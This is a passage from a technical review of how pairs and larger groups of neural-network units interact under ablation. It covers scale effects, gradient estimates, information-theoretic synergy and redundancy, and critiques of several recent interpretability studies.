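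Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, use "synergy" in another sense. They measured how interpretable a neuron in an image classifier is by the average similarity of the five images that excite it most. A pair's synergy is the interpretability of the two neurons' summed activity minus that of the more interpretable neuron. Most pairs had negative synergy, and more strongly correlated pairs tended to have slightly higher synergy. In *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, a "redundant" attention head carries negligible information, and all the other heads are "synergy heads". A head can be redundant in this sense even if no other head does the same work.

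### The interaction depends on the scale

Whether two neurons interact can depend on the scale used for the score. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.8, removing either of two neurons lowers it to 0.4, and removing both lowers it to 0.2. On the probability scale the neurons interact, because removing both lowers the score by 0.6, less than the 0.8 total of the two separate drops. On the log-probability scale they don't interact, because removing one neuron halves the probability whether or not the other has been removed.

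| Score | Intact | One removed | Both removed | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Log-probability | −0.22 | −0.92 | −1.61 | 0 |
| Log-odds | 1.39 | −0.41 | −1.39 | −0.81 |

On the probability scale, each neuron's damage is 0.4 and the joint damage is 0.6, so the damage is sub-additive. But each removal halves the probability whether or not the other neuron is present, which subtracts a constant from the log-probability, so there is no interaction on that scale. The log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which equal the logit difference when there are only two possible answers, give a third result. The results differ because independence means that each removal subtracts a fixed number of percentage points on the probability scale, multiplies the probability by a fixed factor on the log-probability scale, and shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount on the log-odds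 scale.

In a transformer, the logit difference is arguably the best default measure, because the parts of the network add their outputs to a shared stream. Two parts that each contributed 2 to a logit difference of 4 had an apparent interaction of +28 percentage points when measured in probability. If other parts of the network brought the starting difference down to 0, removing the same two parts one after the other would lower the probability from 50% to 12% and then to 2%, for an interaction of −28 points. The two parts contribute the same amounts in both cases, so the sign of the interaction depends only on which end of the softmax curve the prompt is on.

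The problem is worse with accuracy, which can make independent neurons look like backups on easy prompts and like partners on harder ones. Suppose two independent neurons each contribute 3 to the logit difference. On a prompt where the intact difference is 4, the model still answers correctly without either one but fails without both, as in the OR gate. On a prompt where it is 2, removing either neuron makes the answer wrong, as in the AND gate.

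KL divergence produces interactions between independent neurons too. For small changes to the logits, it grows with the square of the change. If two removals shift the logits in the same direction by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the joint damage is proportional to

$$(\delta_1 + \delta_2)^2 = \delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + 2\delta_1\delta_2$$

and the last term is a positive interaction, although the shifts simply add. When the two shifts are equal, the joint damage is twice the sum of the single damages. If they point in opposite directions, the interaction is negative.

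Some interactions keep their sign on every scale that preserves the order of the scores. In the toy network, removing neuron 2 changes nothing while neuron 1 is working, but lowers the score from 3 to 0 once neuron 1 is gone. Changing to another such scale can't turn no change into a change, or a fall into a rise, so this interaction is always positive. Similarly, if each removal hurts but removing both hurts no more than the worse of the two, the interaction is always negative. Such an interaction is much better evidence about the network than a small departure from additivity on one scale. The check has to use the scores on individual prompts, since averaging over easy and hard prompts can hide the pattern.

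### A cheaper estimate

A network with $n$ neurons has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, about 680 million in GPT-2 small, so a method that avoids a separate run for each pair is especially useful. The shortcut for single neurons was a first derivative, and the corresponding shortcut for pairs is the mixed second derivative. This is the rate at which the effect of changing one activation varies with the other activation.

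Let $f(a_i, a_j)$ be the score on one prompt as a function of the two activations, and let zero be the replacement value. The four runs give

$$I = -\big[f(a_i, a_j) - f(0, a_j) - f(a_i, 0) + f(0, 0)\big] \approx -\,a_i a_j\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial a_i\,\partial a_j}$$

The approximation is exact if the second derivative is constant between zero and the actual activations. For example, $f = a_i a_j$ behaves like an AND gate when the activations are 0 or 1. Its mixed derivative is 1, so the estimate at (1, 1) is −1. Likewise, $f = a_i + a_j - a_i a_j$ behaves like an OR gate, and its mixed derivative is −1, so the estimate is +1. Both estimates are correct. One additional pass through the gradient computation gives the derivatives for one neuron paired with all the others, so the number of passes needed to cover every pair grows with $n$ rather than with $n^2$.

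Like the first-order estimate, this one is local and can miss large interactions. Consider $f = \min(a_i + a_j, 1)$ with both activations at 1. Either neuron alone is enough to reach the maximum, so the true interaction is +1. But small changes to the activations leave the score at 1, so the second derivative and the estimate are both 0. The estimate therefore misses pairs in which each neuron fully backs up the other, which are likely the pairs an experimenter cares about most. In networks built only from weighted sums and functions that cut off at zero, the score is made of linear pieces, so the mixed derivative is zero everywhere except at the joins. Smooth activation functions and the products inside attention heads give transformers nonzero second derivatives, but these still describe the score only near the intact activations.

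Chowdhury and colleagues use a version of this estimate to make their measure practical to compute. They multiply the mixed derivative of the logit by the average of $a_i a_j$ over the inputs, then negate the result so that its sign agrees with $+I$. However, averaging the product separately is only accurate if the derivative is about the same for every input. The estimate also assumes that ablated neurons output zero, whereas the paper's main text defines ablation as resetting a neuron to its weights from before fine-tuning. Under that definition, the estimate would need to use the change in each activation instead of the activation itself.

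The choice of score is a more serious problem. They compute a local score by applying the final scoring weights directly after the layer under study, instead of using the model's final output. As printed, that score is a weighted sum of the layer's neuron activations plus terms that don't depend on them. For any two neurons in the layer, both the second derivative and the exact four-run interaction would then be zero, because neither neuron's contribution to the sum depends on the other's. The values they report are not zero, so the actual computation probably includes a nonlinear step that the formula omits, such as normalisation.

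### Synergy as a property of information

Information theory has its own definitions of synergy and redundancy, which require no ablation. They start from mutual information $I(X;Y)$, the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. (The pairwise interaction is also written $I$ by convention, but it is a different quantity.) Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the outputs of two neurons and $Y$ be the target, such as the right answer.

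Amjad and colleagues give two examples of why the information in single neurons isn't enough. In the first, which shows informational synergy, each neuron outputs one of two random bits and $Y$ is their XOR. Knowing one bit leaves $Y$ equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each neuron alone carries 0 bits about $Y$, but together they determine it and carry 1 bit. In the second, which shows informational redundancy, two neurons have identical outputs that reveal $Y$, so each carries 1 bit and together they still carry only 1 bit.

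Most pairs have some of both. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, divides what two sources carry about a target into four parts: a redundant part $R$ that either source provides, unique parts $U_1$ and $U_2$ that only one of them provides, and a synergistic part $S$ that requires both. These satisfy

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S, \qquad I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2$$

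The three equations have four unknowns, so the data alone don't determine the answer, and researchers have to add a definition of one of the parts. Williams and Beer define redundancy by taking the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources provide about each value of $Y$, then averaging over the values. This definition compares how much information the sources provide but ignores whether it is the same information. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent random bits and $Y$ is the pair of them, the definition gives 1 bit of redundancy even though the sources share no information.

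The O-information avoids the need for such a definition by measuring only the balance between redundancy and synergy. For a collection $Z$ of $n$ variables, usually some neurons and the label,

$$\Omega(Z) = (n-2)\,H(Z) + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[H(Z_j) - H(Z \setminus Z_j)\big]$$

where $H$ is the entropy, the uncertainty in bits, and $Z \setminus Z_j$ is the collection without its $j$th member. A positive value means that redundancy dominates and a negative value that synergy does. For two neurons and a target, $\Omega$ equals $R - S$. The XOR gate has an entropy of 2 bits for all three variables, 1 bit for each variable alone and 2 bits for each pair, so $\Omega = 2 + 3 - 6 = -1$. For a duplicated neuron and its target, every one of these entropies is 1 bit, which gives $\Omega = 1 + 3 - 3 = +1$.

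### Does informational synergy predict ablation damage?

In the logic gates, the information measures don't determine the sign of the interaction. The table adds a duplicated pair, in which both neurons output the correct bit $Y$, and shows it with three versions of the downstream wiring. Ablated neurons output 0, and $R$ and $S$ are calculated with Williams and Beer's rule.

| Case | $R$ (bits) | $S$ (bits) | $\Omega$ (bits) | $I(1,2)$ in accuracy |
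|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR gate | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| AND gate | 0.31 | 0.50 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| OR gate | 0.31 | 0.50 | −0.19 | +0.25 |
| Duplicated pair into an OR gate | 1 | 0 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Duplicated pair, only neuron 1 connected | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Duplicated pair into an AND gate | 1 | 0 | +1 | −0.5 |

OR and AND gates have the same information measures but opposite interactions. The duplicated pair is a stronger counterexample because its three versions agree on every statistic of the neurons and the target, and on every intact output. They differ only in how the later wiring would respond to inputs that never occur in the intact network. Amjad and colleagues call duplicated neurons redundant because one can replace the other if the outgoing weights are suitably adjusted. An ablation experiment doesn't adjust the weights, so it may show that the network depends on both copies.

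*Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from theory, arguing that a decomposition of causal effects has to start from the results of interventions because the joint distribution of the variables isn't enough. Its method splits an interventional quantity into synergistic, redundant and unique causal power, using algebra similar to that of partial information decomposition. The paper applies this method to logic gates, cellular automata, chemical networks and language models.

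Information and damage may still be usefully correlated in trained networks, because training may make some kinds of wiring much more common than others. Amjad and colleagues found some evidence of this for single neurons. In the same kind of network where selective neurons mattered more, neurons that had high mutual information with the class also generally mattered more than others in their layer. But ranking neurons by mutual information did little better than chance in two layers. In the second layer of a network for handwritten digits, the neurons were individually informative, but Amjad and colleagues think that many were redundant, like the duplicated neurons feeding the OR gate, which each carry a full bit but have a damage of 0. In the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network, the neurons varied a lot but individually revealed little about the class. Amjad and colleagues interpret this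 as synergy, as in the XOR gate, where each neuron carries no information alone but has a damage of 0.5.

In *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022) applied the O-information to groups of neurons. They trained 20 small networks on handwritten digits. Each network had three hidden layers of 20 neurons and reached at least 96% accuracy. In each layer, they searched for the two groups of neurons that had the lowest and highest O-information when combined with the label. For each search, they tried every group of six, then added neurons to the best group one at a time. They found that redundancy dominated in the first layer and synergy dominated in the last.

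This contradicts Amjad and colleagues, who hold that redundancy increases with depth. Clauw and colleagues attribute the disagreement to pairwise measures, which can't capture what a group carries jointly. The networks also differed in size, and layers of only 20 neurons may have less room for duplicates than layers of 100 or more. Another possible reason is the way Clauw and colleagues estimated entropy. They transformed each variable to have a normal distribution, then used the formula for jointly normal variables, which depends only on the correlations between pairs. This method can detect some synergy, but in an XOR gate, the textbook case, all those correlations are zero, so the estimate would be 0 where the true value is −1.

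To test importance, Clauw and colleagues reset the best synergistic groups to their initial weights and retrained them with the other neurons frozen. Accuracy fell less than it did for random groups or for groups of the neurons with the highest individual mutual information, which performed about as well as random ones. They chose retraining because an ablated network has to process activations unlike any that occurred in training, and they saw no way to separate the effect of those activations from the neurons' real importance. Retraining shows that synergistic groups are a good basis for learning the task again, but it doesn't show how much the trained network would lose without them.

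Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) make the largest claims for informational synergy in language models, in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They gave models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families 60 prompts, ranging from grammar correction to creative writing, and had them generate 100 tokens for each. At every token they recorded the length of each attention head's output vector. For every pair of heads, they then measured the information that the two lengths at one token give about the two lengths at the next. They count this information as synergy if it is available only from both heads together at both tokens, and as redundancy if it is available from either head alone at both tokens.

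They averaged these values over each head's pairs, ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other. The most synergistic heads were in the middle layers, and the early and late layers were mostly redundant. The experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite, which are alternative blocks that the model chooses between for each token, showed the same pattern. The pattern was missing from the earliest training checkpoints of Pythia 1B and emerged gradually, so the model learns it.

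Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then removed heads in order of synergy. This changed the model's output, measured by KL divergence, more than removing heads in random order did, with five random orders for comparison. They also added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic 25% of heads. This lowered the score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, much more than adding noise to random heads did. Adding noise to the most redundant heads did the least harm. The results held across the models they tested, which is good evidence that the synergy ranking identifies heads that matter.

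It is weaker evidence that the heads matter because they are synergistic. High-synergy heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while random heads come from all depths and redundant heads come mostly from the two ends. The paper describes no comparison between high- and low-synergy heads at the same depth, so the results could arise because the middle layers matter for other reasons. Several pruning studies had found the middle layers largely dispensable. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that those studies tested tasks that require little integration of information. This is plausible, but they did not test it by removing heads and comparing tasks that need different amounts of integration.

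The measure also differs from what ablation tests. It captures how well the heads predict each other's next output lengths and doesn't take the right answer into account. Two outputs of equal length are therefore indistinguishable even if one favours "Mary" and the other "John", and the researchers acknowledge this loss of detail. They also never measured $I(i,j)$. Removing a group can do great damage because its members have large single effects, even if they don't interact.

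Disrupting redundant heads had little effect. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues expected this because redundancy makes a system robust. But redundancy protects a network against losing one copy, and they disrupted a quarter of the heads at once. If those heads were backups for one another, disrupting them all should have caused super-additive damage. Either their backups were among the other heads, or heads whose output lengths carry the same information don't perform the same function.

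Their last experiment trained only half of the heads in a mathematical model with 1.5 billion parameters. With reinforcement learning, training the more synergistic half gave better results on MATH than training a random half, by about 1.4 standard deviations (Hedges' $g$, which corrects for small samples), and better than training the more redundant half, by about 5.0. Each condition had only five runs, so the exact sizes are uncertain. With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions, there was no significant difference. The choice of heads is again correlated with depth, so this experiment doesn't separate the two explanations either.

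*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) cites the ablation result and infers that, in general, targeted damage makes synergistic information collapse sharply, while redundant codes degrade gracefully. The XOR gate fits this rule, since removing one neuron is enough to reduce accuracy to chance. The duplicated pair feeding an OR gate fits it only until the first copy is removed, because removing the second then destroys all the information the pair carried.

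## What have pairwise ablations found in trained networks?

A pairwise interaction is worth measuring only if it reveals something the two single effects don't, and studies disagree about whether it does. Some report that pair scores identify important units that simpler methods miss, while others report that adding up single effects is good enough. Even one layer of a large model has too many pairs to ablate each in turn, so researchers either estimate pair scores from gradients or ablate pairs among a few dozen units that already look important.

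### From pair scores to groups of neurons

Chowdhury and colleagues, whose Pairwise Ablation Synergy has the sign problem described above, went furthest in building groups from pair scores. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B on 500,000 pairs of a search query and a passage. One task was to score passages for relevance, and another was to predict the covered query term ratio, the share of the query's distinct words that appear in the passage.

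Their fine-tuning method, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to add to them. They applied it only to the MLP blocks in layers 7 to 14. To ablate a neuron, they removed its correction, which restored its original weights. The neuron still responds to the input, so the damage shows how much the model depends on what fine-tuning changed in the neuron. The model may depend much more on the neuron as a whole.

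A layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons and about 103 million pairs, so Chowdhury and colleagues estimated the pair scores $\phi(i,j)$ from gradients. They then turned the scores into groups, which they call coalitions, using an algorithm from game theory. For a neuron $i$ in a set $S$, the choice set $\text{Ch}(i,S)$ contains the three other members with the highest pair scores with $i$. The neuron's utility in $S$ is the average of those scores:

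$$u_i(S) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \in \text{Ch}(i,S)} \phi(i,j)$$

The algorithm has four steps.

1. Draw 800,000 sets of 2 to 10 neurons and keep the 80,000 with the highest average utility.
2. For each neuron, find the kept set in which its utility is highest, and draw an arrow from the neuron to each member of its choice set there.
3. Look for a group in which the arrows lead from every neuron to every other, directly or through other members, and no arrow leads out. This group is a coalition.
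4. Remove the coalition and repeat steps 2 and 3 on the remaining neurons until none are left.

Suppose each neuron has two arrows instead of three. Neurons A, B and C point to one another, D points to E and A, and E points to D and A. A, B and C form a coalition, but D and E don't yet, because both also point to A. Once A, B and C are gone, D and E have only each other to point to, so they form the second coalition.

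Every step of the search uses only pair scores, so a set of ten neurons ranks highly if its members have high pair scores with one another, regardless of what removing all ten would do. The method ablates three or more neurons together only afterwards, to test the finished coalitions.

Chowdhury and colleagues also claim that the coalitions are approximately stable. A set of neurons "blocks" a division of the layer if all its members would have a higher utility in that set than in their own coalitions. In a perfectly stable division no such set exists. Nobody can check every set, so the guarantee covers only sets drawn from the sampling distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that supplies the candidates. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

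$$\Pr_{S \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[S \text{ blocks the division}\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Chowdhury and colleagues chose $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, so up to a tenth of the sets drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ may still block the division. The guarantee doesn't cover sets that $\mathcal{D}$ never produces, such as any set of more than ten neurons, although each layer ends up with one coalition of over 150. It also requires on the order of $n^2\varepsilon^{-1}\log(n/\delta)$ samples per round. For 14,336 neurons this is about 24 billion, apart from an unstated constant factor, and they drew 800,000. Even with enough samples, stability would describe only the pair scores, so a stable coalition could still be harmless to remove.

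The joint ablations show that resetting a coalition harms performance. On queries from two held-out test sets, resetting one coalition raised the squared error on the covered query term ratio by 0.11 in LLaMA, 0.13 in Mistral and 0.14 in Pythia. Resetting groups found by two standard clustering methods raised it by 0.02 to 0.03, and resetting random groups raised it by at most 0.01. On the relevance task, resetting a coalition lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by 0.14 to 0.17, while resetting a cluster lowered it by 0.03 to 0.04. The fine-tuned models scored about 0.75 on this measure, up from 0.18 before fine-tuning.

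Resetting a single coalition therefore erased at least a quarter of the model's gain from fine-tuning. This can hardly be typical, because each layer has about 500 coalitions, about 100 of them pairs. The reported averages probably describe selected coalitions. If so, the comparison with clusters depends partly on size, because coalitions range from 2 neurons to over 150, while most clusters have 20 to 45. But size can't be the whole explanation, because resetting random groups with the same mix of sizes as the coalitions did almost no damage.

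This is good evidence that the coalitions contain important neurons, but it doesn't show that interactions make them important. Chowdhury and colleagues did not compare the coalitions with equally large groups of the neurons with the largest individual effects. Their gradient estimate multiplies by the average of $a_i a_j$, so it favours strongly active neurons, which may well matter individually. They also built coalitions from their other pair score, which uses correlated activations and output directions but no estimate of ablation damage. On the covered query term ratio, these coalitions did 57% to 69% as much damage as those built from ablation scores.

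They report that their coalitions have more synergy than the clusters, but they measure a coalition's synergy by averaging the pairwise interactions within it. Groups chosen for high pairwise scores should do well on that measure. A more informative test would compare the damage from ablating a whole coalition with the summed damage from ablating each member alone.

Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses a local score instead of the model's final output, and that it leaves out attention and all higher-order interactions. They also note that it assigns each neuron to only one coalition, although neurons in early layers often serve several purposes.

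### Testing whether single effects are enough

All these coalitions lie within a single layer, and *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) argues that neurons in the same layer don't interact. Each neuron in a layer computes its activation from the same input, so ablating one leaves the others' activations unchanged. The paper concludes that the joint effect of ablating two such neurons is exactly the sum of their single effects. This is true for the layer's own output but needn't be for the model's final output, because later layers can combine the two changes nonlinearly. In the toy network, neurons 1 and 2 are in the same layer but interact through neuron 3.

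Liu and colleagues also measured pairs. They ranked MLP neurons by their estimated contribution to behaviours such as refusing a harmful request. For refusal, the metric is the average logit of words like "Sorry" minus the average logit of words like "Sure". In each of four models they ablated all 105 pairs among the top 15 neurons and calculated how far each pair departed from additivity:

$$\epsilon_{ij} = \frac{|D(i,j) - D(i) - D(j)|}{|D(i,j)|}$$

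| Model | Average $\epsilon$, same layer | Average $\epsilon$, different layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.064 | 0.259 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.48 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.89 |

They treat the last two rows as noise. In those models the single effects were too small to measure reliably, so the formula divides by a joint effect close to zero.

The Qwen3-4B figures include only pairs in which at least one neuron had an effect above 0.5, so they are weaker evidence for additivity than they appear. If one neuron has an effect of 0.5 and the other 0.01, and ablating the first doubles the effect of the second, $\epsilon$ is still only about 0.02. The result mainly shows that weak neurons don't change the effects of strong ones.

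The clearest comparison comes from Llama-3.1-8B, where the interaction averaged about a quarter of the joint effect for pairs in different layers, four times the figure for pairs in the same layer. Liu and colleagues take this gap to confirm their argument about layers. However, seven of the 15 neurons were in the model's last layer, where no later layer can combine their effects. Many of the same-layer pairs could therefore interact very little, and the result doesn't show that same-layer pairs are additive earlier in the model.

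In a second test, Liu and colleagues used 16 prompts and ablated pairs of neurons from different layers, with 184 pairs among the top 30 neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 among the top 20 in Qwen3-4B. For each prompt, they compared the sum of the interactions with the "single-neuron deficit", presumably the part of the group's joint effect that the single effects leave unexplained. The correlation across prompts was 0.20 in Llama and 0.18 in Qwen. They conclude that the interactions are noisy and don't add up to a consistent correction, so a ranking that sums single effects is adequate as a first approximation.

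Sixteen prompts are too few to establish this. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.20 runs from about −0.33 to 0.63, so the data are compatible with no relationship or with a fairly strong one. A low correlation would also be weak evidence for additivity if the deficit is what it appears to be, because the single effects would still not explain the joint effect. The explanation would then lie outside the pairwise interactions, possibly in higher-order ones.

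Another problem is that the test included only neurons that an additive ranking had placed near the top. In the toy network, neuron 2 has a single effect of 0, so it would never rank near the top, and the only interacting pair would go untested. The results therefore support using an additive ranking to compare neurons that already rank highly, but they are not evidence that the ranking found all the important neurons.

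### Rescuing units just below the cut-off

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, used pair scores to reconsider units that an additive ranking only narrowly rejects. Their units are features of cross-layer transcoders for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. A cross-layer transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate a model's MLP blocks. It has hundreds of thousands of features, only a small fraction of which are active on any prompt, and each feature can write to several later layers. For each prompt, they kept the $K$ most important feature occurrences (a feature at one token position), pruned the rest, and measured the KL divergence between the original model's prediction and the pruned version's. They pay for another language model to describe every feature they keep, so a small $K$ saves money.

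Their basic method ranks features by a gradient estimate of their single effects. The extended version, FAP-Synergy, re-ranks the features near the cut-off. For each of these features $b$, it samples eight partners $c$ from the features that are safely above the cut-off and measures

$$\text{Syn}(b,c) = \mathcal{M}(\{b,c\}) - \mathcal{M}(\{b\}) - \mathcal{M}(\{c\})$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is how much of the model's performance the listed features recover. A positive value means that the two features together recover more than the sum of what each recovers alone, as in the AND gate. The method takes the median over the eight partners and divides it by the partners' own median effect. It replaces negative results with zero, multiplies by three and adds the result to the feature's standardised gradient score.

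One feature rescued in this way responds to tokens that begin with "J". It had a synergy of +0.156 with a later feature that detects given names. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model uses the first letter as extra evidence that a word like "Jacob" is a name.

They tested the method on 2,000 prompts from the name task and on a second task involving documentation for Python functions. The table gives the average KL divergence, where lower is better. "Measured single effects" means ranking features by patching each one individually.

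| Task and model | Gradient, $K=50$ | With pair scores, $K=50$ | Measured single effects, $K=50$ | Gradient, $K=100$ | With pair scores, $K=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, Llama | 1.33 | 1.22 | 1.26 | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| Names, Gemma | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Documentation, Llama | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Documentation, Gemma | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

With 50 features, pair scores improved on the gradient ranking in every row. On the name task, the improvement was about the same as from adding 25 features, since the gradient ranking reached 1.22 on Llama and 0.81 on Gemma only at $K=75$. The gain almost disappeared with 100 features, and by 400 there was none. Chen and colleagues explain that a large enough set already includes most of the features that matter, so the order near the cut-off makes little difference.

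The effect at $K=100$ was also small in their tuning experiment, where they tried 30 settings on 500 other prompts. All 30 lowered the average divergence, but the best reduced it from 1.140 by only 0.001, less than 0.1%.

The gains at $K=50$ are also less clear when pair scores are compared with measured single effects rather than an approximation to them. Pair scores consistently did better than the approximation. They did better than the measured effects on both tasks on Llama, but on neither task on Gemma.

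Ranking features by their measured single effects has a different weakness, which appears at larger $K$. At $K=200$ on the name task in Llama, this ranking gave a divergence of 1.22, compared with 0.85 for the gradient ranking. In Llama, only about 255 of the roughly 4,200 active feature occurrences on a prompt had a nonzero effect when patched alone, so the ranking of the rest was effectively random. Chen and colleagues attribute the missing effects to redundancy, with other features compensating for the patched one.

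FAP-Synergy ignores this redundancy because it replaces negative pair scores with zero. The "J" feature had a synergy of −0.375 with a feature that detects "Jacob", much larger in magnitude than its positive score with the name detector. Chen and colleagues discard negative scores so that redundant features don't fall below their gradient ranking. But with only 50 places, two features that do the same job waste one. A version that also used negative scores might do better when places are limited, though Chen and colleagues did not report testing one.

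### When did pair terms improve on single effects?

*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) gives the most direct comparison. The method fits a model that predicts an intervention's effect by adding up single effects, then checks its predictions on held-out interventions. It adds pair terms only if the errors are larger than noise would explain and the extra terms reliably reduce them.

On the name task in GPT-2 small, pair terms helped. Of the three that Erramilli tested, the most useful was the interaction between the group of heads that raises the right name's score and the group that lowers it. On refusal in Qwen-2.5-7B, the additive model explained 98.3% of the variation in new interventions after a simple calibration, and adding pair terms did not detectably improve it.

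The calibration matters because a gradient estimate can be wrong even without any interaction. In another of Erramilli's tests, gradient estimates explained 81.8% of the variation when the interventions were large. Multiplying all the estimates by one fitted constant raised this to 96.0%. An experimenter who added pair terms without first calibrating the gradients might have credited the pairs with an improvement that a single constant could provide.

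Other work on the name task also finds interactions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports strong pairwise interactions among the main name-copying heads in GPT-2 small and their backups, while the effects of heads in a random set of the same size are roughly additive. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) searched for the responsible heads and MLP blocks in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using five versions of the task with different names. Three of the five circuits contained both a head and an MLP block, and Khemais measured the interaction for one such pair in each. The interactions were 12%, 33% and 7% of the sum of the two single effects. The last was sub-additive, and Khemais found no rule that predicts the sign. These results suggest that interactions between layers are sometimes too large to ignore, but three pairs are too few to estimate how often.

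The two studies of refusal found that pair terms added little, while studies of the name task keep finding interactions. The difference may come from the behaviours themselves, since researchers already knew that the name task involves backup heads. It may also come from the size of the units, since Liu and colleagues ablated single neurons, whereas most of the name-task studies ablated heads, groups of heads or whole MLP blocks.

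Activation size matters because an interaction depends on the product of two changes. In the gradient estimate for a pair, the interaction is proportional to $a_i a_j$. If both activations are ten times smaller, each single effect falls by a factor of about 10 and the interaction by about 100. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove a related result, that the interaction between one component and everything that bypasses it is at most the change in the component times the change in the bypass times the curvature of the later computation.

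To check how much this matters, they scored the attention heads in GPT-2 small in two ways. One score came from replacing a head's output in a normal run with its output on an altered prompt, and the other from restoring the head's normal output in a run on the altered prompt. The two scores differ by exactly the interaction. When the altered prompt changed one word between singular and plural, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996. In the name task, with an altered prompt that differed more from the original, the correlation was 0.509. Experiments with closely matched prompts will therefore tend to find small interactions, even in a model where larger changes would produce substantial ones.

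Small pairwise interactions can matter in a large group of neurons, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of neurons. Suppose 1,000 neurons each have a single effect of 0.01 and every pair has an interaction of +0.0001. Each interaction is a hundredth of a single effect, and someone testing one pair would probably dismiss it as noise. But the single effects add up to 10, and the 499,500 interactions add up to about 50. If the interactions had mixed signs, they could cancel almost completely. Liu and colleagues were therefore right to examine the total over many pairs, although they would have needed many more prompts to measure it.

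## What can pairs not show?

Even a perfect measurement of every pair can miss a group that matters. Suppose the score is 1 as long as at least one of three neurons still works. Removing any one or two of them leaves the score at 1, but removing all three lowers it to 0. Each neuron's individual effect is 0, and so is every pairwise interaction, so an experimenter who stopped at pairs would conclude that none of the three neurons does anything.

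The damage of 1 is a third-order interaction, the part of the joint damage that remains after subtracting the three single effects and the three pairwise interactions. Writing out each pairwise interaction in terms of damages gives

$$I(i,j,k) = D(i,j,k) - D(i,j) - D(i,k) - D(j,k) + D(i) + D(j) + D(k)$$

This takes eight runs, one with the intact network and seven with one or more of the three neurons removed. In the example, the result is 1 − 0 + 0 = 1.

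### Interactions of any order

The same pattern of alternating signs works for a set $T$ of any size:

$$I(T) = \sum_{A \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|A|}\, D(A)$$

The sum covers every subset $A$ of $T$, with a plus sign if $A$ leaves out an even number of $T$'s members and a minus sign if it leaves out an odd number. Mathematicians call this the Möbius transform. Running it backwards recovers the damage from any set:

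$$D(M) = \sum_{\varnothing \neq T \subseteq M} I(T)$$

*Conditional Co-Ablation* applies this decomposition to transformers and notes that stopping at pairs omits the higher-order terms. Those terms can account for anything from none of the effect to all of it, as in the example.

Geneticists use the same formula for interactions between mutations, which they call epistasis. *Learning the pattern of epistasis linking genotype and phenotype in a protein* applies it to all $2^{13}$ = 8,192 combinations of mutations at 13 positions. The paper defines each higher-order interaction as the change in the interaction one order lower when one more mutation is present. For neurons, the third-order interaction is therefore the pairwise interaction of $i$ and $j$ with $k$ ablated, minus their pairwise interaction with $k$ working.

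In the toy network from earlier, neurons 1 and 2 have a pairwise interaction of 3 because either can switch on neuron 3. With neuron 3 ablated, they have nothing to switch on, so their interaction is 0. The third-order interaction is the change, 0 − 3 = −3. It cancels the pairwise term, which is why the single effects happened to add up to the damage from removing all three neurons.

The sign of a third-order interaction is harder to interpret than the sign of a pairwise one. The table compares three circuits on a prompt where all three neurons output 1.

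| The score stays at 1 as long as | One removed | Two removed | Three removed | Each pairwise interaction | Third-order interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least one neuron works | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| at least two neurons work | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 | −2 |
| all three neurons work | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |

Both rows have a third-order interaction of +1, even though the neurons in the top row can all replace one another and those in the bottom row can't replace one another at all. An experimenter also needs the single effects and pairwise interactions to tell the two rows apart.

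Pairwise effects are also easy to mistake for a third-order interaction. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studies a network trained on single-cell biological data. The paper reports all seven ablations for each of eight sets of three learned features, and concludes that redundancy increases with interaction order. An earlier study of 20 pairs found a median "redundancy ratio" of 0.74, presumably the joint effect divided by the sum of the single effects.

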